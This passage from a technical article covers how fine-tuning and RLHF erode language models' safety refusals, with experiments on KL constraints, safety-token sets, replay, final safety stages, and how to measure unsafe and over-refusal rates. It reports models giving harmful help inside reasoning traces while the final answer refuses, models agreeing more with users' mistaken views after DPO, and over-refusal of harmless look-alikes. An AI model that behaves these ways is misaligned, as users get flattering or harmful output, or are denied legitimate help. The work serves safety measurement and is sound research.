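On harmless data, warm-up alone gave nearly all the protection and did not reduce accuracy. Most of the damage happens early. After ten steps on the summaries and database queries, the rate of harmful answers reached 22.1% and 13.6%, and it rose by less than four points over the hundreds of steps that followed. The constraint mattered much more when the fine-tuning data contained harmful answers. In one such test, the rate of harmful answers was 89.4% with warm-up alone and 4.6% with the constraint added. A strong constraint at every position also kept the model safe, but the model could hardly learn the mathematics.

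Qi and colleagues show that their loss can be derived from a KL-regularised reinforcement learning objective with a different β at each position. They tested it only for supervised fine-tuning, so its effect in RLHF is uncertain.

Training can also extend refusal beyond the opening of a response. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 model on 256 examples of responses that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. Given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully 57.0% of the time and the retrained one 4.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from running DPO in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe responses, its measure of how strongly training suppresses each token averaged 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. A KL penalty that uses the model from before such training as its reference would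 limit these changes, which is another reason to choose a reference that already refuses well.

### Constraining only safety-related tokens

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, March 2026) presents a method that selects tokens by their identity instead of their position. The paper argues that during fine-tuning, an ordinary KL constraint fails to preserve refusals if it is weak and prevents the model from learning the new task if it is strong.

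The researchers had a safety-trained model respond to harmful prompts, then compared the probabilities that it and its pretrained version gave to every possible next token. The safety set is the 50 tokens whose average probability rose most from the pretrained to the safety-trained model. It includes "cannot" and "'m", but also ordinary words such as "or" and "provide". Making these tokens more likely in a pretrained model cut its rate of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%. Blocking them raised the rate to 41.5%, and doing either to random tokens changed little. The researchers didn't report how the boost affected responses to harmless prompts, which a model more likely to say "cannot" might also refuse.

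During fine-tuning, a KL term keeps the model close to the reference only on the 50 tokens in the safety set, with more weight on those whose probability safety training had raised most. Harmful text in the training data can distort the reference model's predictions, so the method mixes in predictions that the reference makes without seeing the prompt. Implementers should check whether the code rescales both models' probabilities to add up to one within the set, because the total probability of the 50 tokens could then fall without increasing the penalty.

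Wang and colleagues tested three tasks, four models and training sets with up to 10% harmful data. They report harmful-answer rates of 5.75% to 9.27% on one benchmark and 13.5% to 29.5% on another, with task accuracy close to that of unconstrained fine-tuning. These experiments also used supervised fine-tuning. The idea has a further limit in RLHF, because a model can decline politely, or answer only the safe part of a request, without using any of the listed words.

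### Safety prompts, replay and a final safety stage

Keeping harmful prompts in the reinforcement learning mix, with a suitable reward, protects refusals more directly than a KL penalty does. The mix can also change as the model improves. *Safe RLHF* adjusted its mix before every round, combining ordinary prompts, safety prompts the model already handled, safety prompts it still failed, and, from the second round, new prompts from red-teaming.

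Latif and colleagues designed a reward that covers both errors. A judge model grades harm in the final answer ($g_{\text{ans}}$) and in the *reasoning trace*, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer ($g_{\text{tr}}$), from 1 for none to 5 for complete harmful help. On harmless prompts it grades helpfulness, $g_{\text{help}}$, from 1 to 5. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.75\,\dfrac{5-g_{\text{ans}}}{4} + 0.25\,\dfrac{5-g_{\text{tr}}}{4} & \text{on harmful prompts,}\\[2ex] \dfrac{g_{\text{help}}-1}{4} & \text{on harmless prompts,}\end{cases}$$

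and zero if the model never reaches an answer. A response that works out the robbery plan in its trace and then refuses gets 0.75, while a clean refusal gets 1. Refusing the question about why robberies have become rarer gets 0. A good reward isn't sufficient, however, since their GRPO run with this one left the unsafe rate almost unchanged.

Many reasoning recipes leave safety out of reinforcement learning. In the *Olmo 3* reasoning models, safety prompts made up about 4% of the SFT data for the 7B model and 6% of the DPO data, but the roughly 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts have no safety category. Some of the chat prompts come from real users and may be harmful, but a judge model scored the responses to them on general quality. *Olmo 3* also reports that training only on precise instruction-following made chat responses worse, while training on a mixture of domains kept performance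 high on both. The paper doesn't test refusals this way, but a behaviour missing from the mix could decline for the same reason.

*Replay* mixes examples from an earlier training stage into the current one. *Safe RLHF* did this by adding the SFT loss to the reinforcement learning loss, with a coefficient of 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. The replayed data taught the model to follow instructions, so it protected general ability. To protect refusals, the replayed examples have to include refusals, along with helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Qi and colleagues replayed the model's own earlier responses to ordinary instructions, which avoids teaching it another model's style.

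A final safety stage may need very little data if the examples are well chosen. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) selected the examples on which a reasoning model's internal signs of refusal fell most sharply just before the answer. Training on these examples, 1.7% of the usual safety data, improved safety about as much as training on all of it.

Latif and colleagues repaired VibeThinker-3B's safety behaviour with 30 prompts, half of them harmless. Their method tries small random changes to the weights, moves towards those that earn more reward, and pulls the weights back towards their starting values. It lowered the unsafe rate from 15.4% to 9.9%, while mathematics accuracy fell from 93.0% to 92.5%. Without the pull towards the starting values, the unsafe rate fell only to 13.8%. Limiting how far the weights move therefore seems to help here, although each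 version had only one training run, and the judge that scored the test also supplied the reward.

The main risk of ending training with a safety stage is still new over-refusal, and Latif and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a proper test for it. A developer who can still change the main run should first add safety prompts there, then use a final stage for any remaining safety losses.

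### What to measure

The basic results are the unsafe rate on harmful prompts and the over-refusal rate on harmless look-alikes. Neither test set should include prompts used to train the model or choose between versions. Latif and colleagues had checked earlier runs on the same 200 test prompts, and they say new prompts are needed to confirm their result.

Developers should run the tests after every training stage, and preferably during each stage too. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) points out that comparing the SFT and final Olmo 3 models would miss behaviour that increases early in reinforcement learning and decreases later. A developer who tests only the final model can't tell which checkpoint to return to.

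Reasoning models need separate judgements for the trace and the answer. Latif and colleagues found that Qwen3 models of four sizes gave unsafe final answers 1.7 to 9.2 percentage points more often with "thinking" switched on than with it off, on prompts answered in both modes. When they also counted unsafe traces, the increase was 5.2 to 13.4 points. The weights were identical in both modes, so a model needs testing in every mode that users can select. *Olmo 3* reports scores calculated after the traces were removed, so its results can't show harmful help that appears only in the traces.

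A reasoning trace that identifies a request as harmful doesn't guarantee a refusal either. Yin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from a model's hidden states. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Cutting the reasoning short made these models refuse more often.

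Missing answers should be counted separately from safe ones. VibeThinker-3B reached a final answer on only 765 of 1,200 prompts, and 140 of those answers (18.3%) were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7%. A judge's labels can also be inconsistent. In another test of the same model, the judge marked 41 of 1,600 complete responses as safe but marked the answers they contained as unsafe. People should check a sample of every kind of label.

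The wording of a request can affect compliance more than a training stage does. One small Qwen model complied with 13.1% of the original prompts in SORRY-Bench, but with 91.5% when they were reworded in the most effective of 20 styles. A test set with only plain requests will miss such failures.

### Olmo 3 from stage to stage

Latif and colleagues tested the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, which has an Instruct branch for ordinary chat and a Think branch for reasoning. The table shows the share of final answers judged unsafe. The last column is based on SORRY-Bench's own judge, which uses a broader definition of compliance.

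| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct, SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think, SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |

SFT brought most of the improvement, and DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches on every measure. The difference between 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench is four answers out of 436, and when Latif and colleagues ran the Instruct SFT model again with the same settings, it also scored 3.9%. The other two columns are more informative. Their unsafe rates rose by 5.0 and 9.9 points between SFT and the final Instruct model, while the repeat run differed from the first by 0.6 and 0.5 points. The final Instruct model is therefore probably less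 safe than its SFT version. The study has no over-refusal figures for these models, so some of the change after SFT could be the model becoming less overcautious.

*Olmo 3* reports a different pattern on its own safety score, where higher is better. For Instruct, the score went from 89.5 after SFT to 89.9 after DPO and 87.6 at the end of training. For Think, it went from 65.8 to 67.7 to 70.7 at the same stages. The two sets of results come from different prompts and judges, and they conflict on whether DPO made the models less safe.

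Even where the measurements agree, they don't isolate a cause, because each stage changes both the data and the method. The Think branch's preference pairs always ranked a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model above one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. If the small model refused a harmful prompt and the large one complied, the pair rewarded compliance. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the Instruct branch combined 125,000 pairs of this kind with 125,000 judged by a GPT model. The 7B model's tendency to agree with users' mistaken views more than doubled after DPO. This tendency was weaker after training on only the judged pairs than on only the large-against-small pairs, so the choice of pairs can change behaviour under the same algorithm.

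The reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty and no category of safety prompts, but the SORRY-Bench rate still fell in both branches. Leaving out the penalty evidently doesn't always make a model less safe, but the penalty's effect here is unknown without a matching run that includes it. The Instruct and Think branches also differ in data and objectives, so the gap between them doesn't measure how reasoning affects safety.

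For a controlled test, a developer could start from the same SFT checkpoint and run DPO with and without the large-against-small pairs on harmful prompts, then run reinforcement learning with and without the KL penalty, several times each. This would take a modest amount of compute. *WildTrace* repeated the Instruct DPO stage on eight GPUs, in one pass over the data with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

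### Sixteen unsafe answers against 32

Suppose a model gives 16 unsafe answers to 400 harmful prompts before a training stage and 32 afterwards. The unsafe rate has doubled from 4% to 8%. Latif and colleagues use Wilson intervals, which remain reliable for small percentages. Here the 95% intervals are 2.5% to 6.4% and 5.7% to 11.1%. They overlap slightly, but that doesn't mean that the difference could easily be chance. The interval for the difference itself, in percentage points, is

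$$4 \pm 1.96 \times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{400} + \frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{400}} \approx 4 \pm 3.3.$$

The increase is therefore probably real, but it could be anything from 0.7 to 7.3 points.

This calculation treats the two tests as if they used different prompts. When the prompts are the same, the comparison depends on those where the result changed. Suppose 10 prompts got unsafe answers both times, 6 only before and 22 only afterwards. If the stage had made no difference, changes in both directions would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 6 to 22 would occur about 0.4% of the time (McNemar's test). The interval for the increase narrows to 1.4 to 6.6 points.

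Neither interval accounts for errors by the judge or differences between training runs. Repeating the test on the same checkpoint shows how much the result varies when the model hasn't changed. For Olmo 3, a repeat changed about 1% of the results overall. The over-refusal rate helps to interpret the increase. If refusals of harmless look-alikes fell from 12% to 6% over the same stage, the model has probably become more willing to answer in general. If they stayed at 12%, the loss of refusals is more specific to harmful requests.

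### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate rises, over-refusal falls | The reward or the labels favour complying | Score refusals and harmful answers to the same prompts with the training reward |
| Unsafe rate falls, over-refusal rises | Too few harmless look-alikes, or an over-optimised safety reward | Which harmless prompts the model refuses, and how closely they resemble the training prompts |
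| Both rates rise | The model distinguishes the two kinds of prompt less well, or its general ability has declined | Read responses, and test ordinary tasks |
| Reported KL divergence is small, but refusals have gone | The batch has few or no harmful prompts, or the figure is an average per token | Divergence on harmful prompts alone, by position |
| DPO loss improves while preferred responses become less likely and harmful ones more likely | Likelihood displacement | Pairs with two refusals or none |
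| Refusals fall within the first few updates | The learning rate starts too high | Repeat the run with warm-up |
| Refusals decline over several rounds, each with a small divergence | The developer reset the reference after each round | Divergence from the original reference |
| The model refuses with the system prompt but not without it | Safety training always included the system prompt | Results in ordinary chat |
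| The answer refuses, but the trace contains harmful help | The reward or the judge covered only the answer | Separate rates for trace and answer |
| Unsafe rate falls, and fewer responses reach an answer | The test counts missing answers as safe | Unsafe rate among completed answers, and the share completed |
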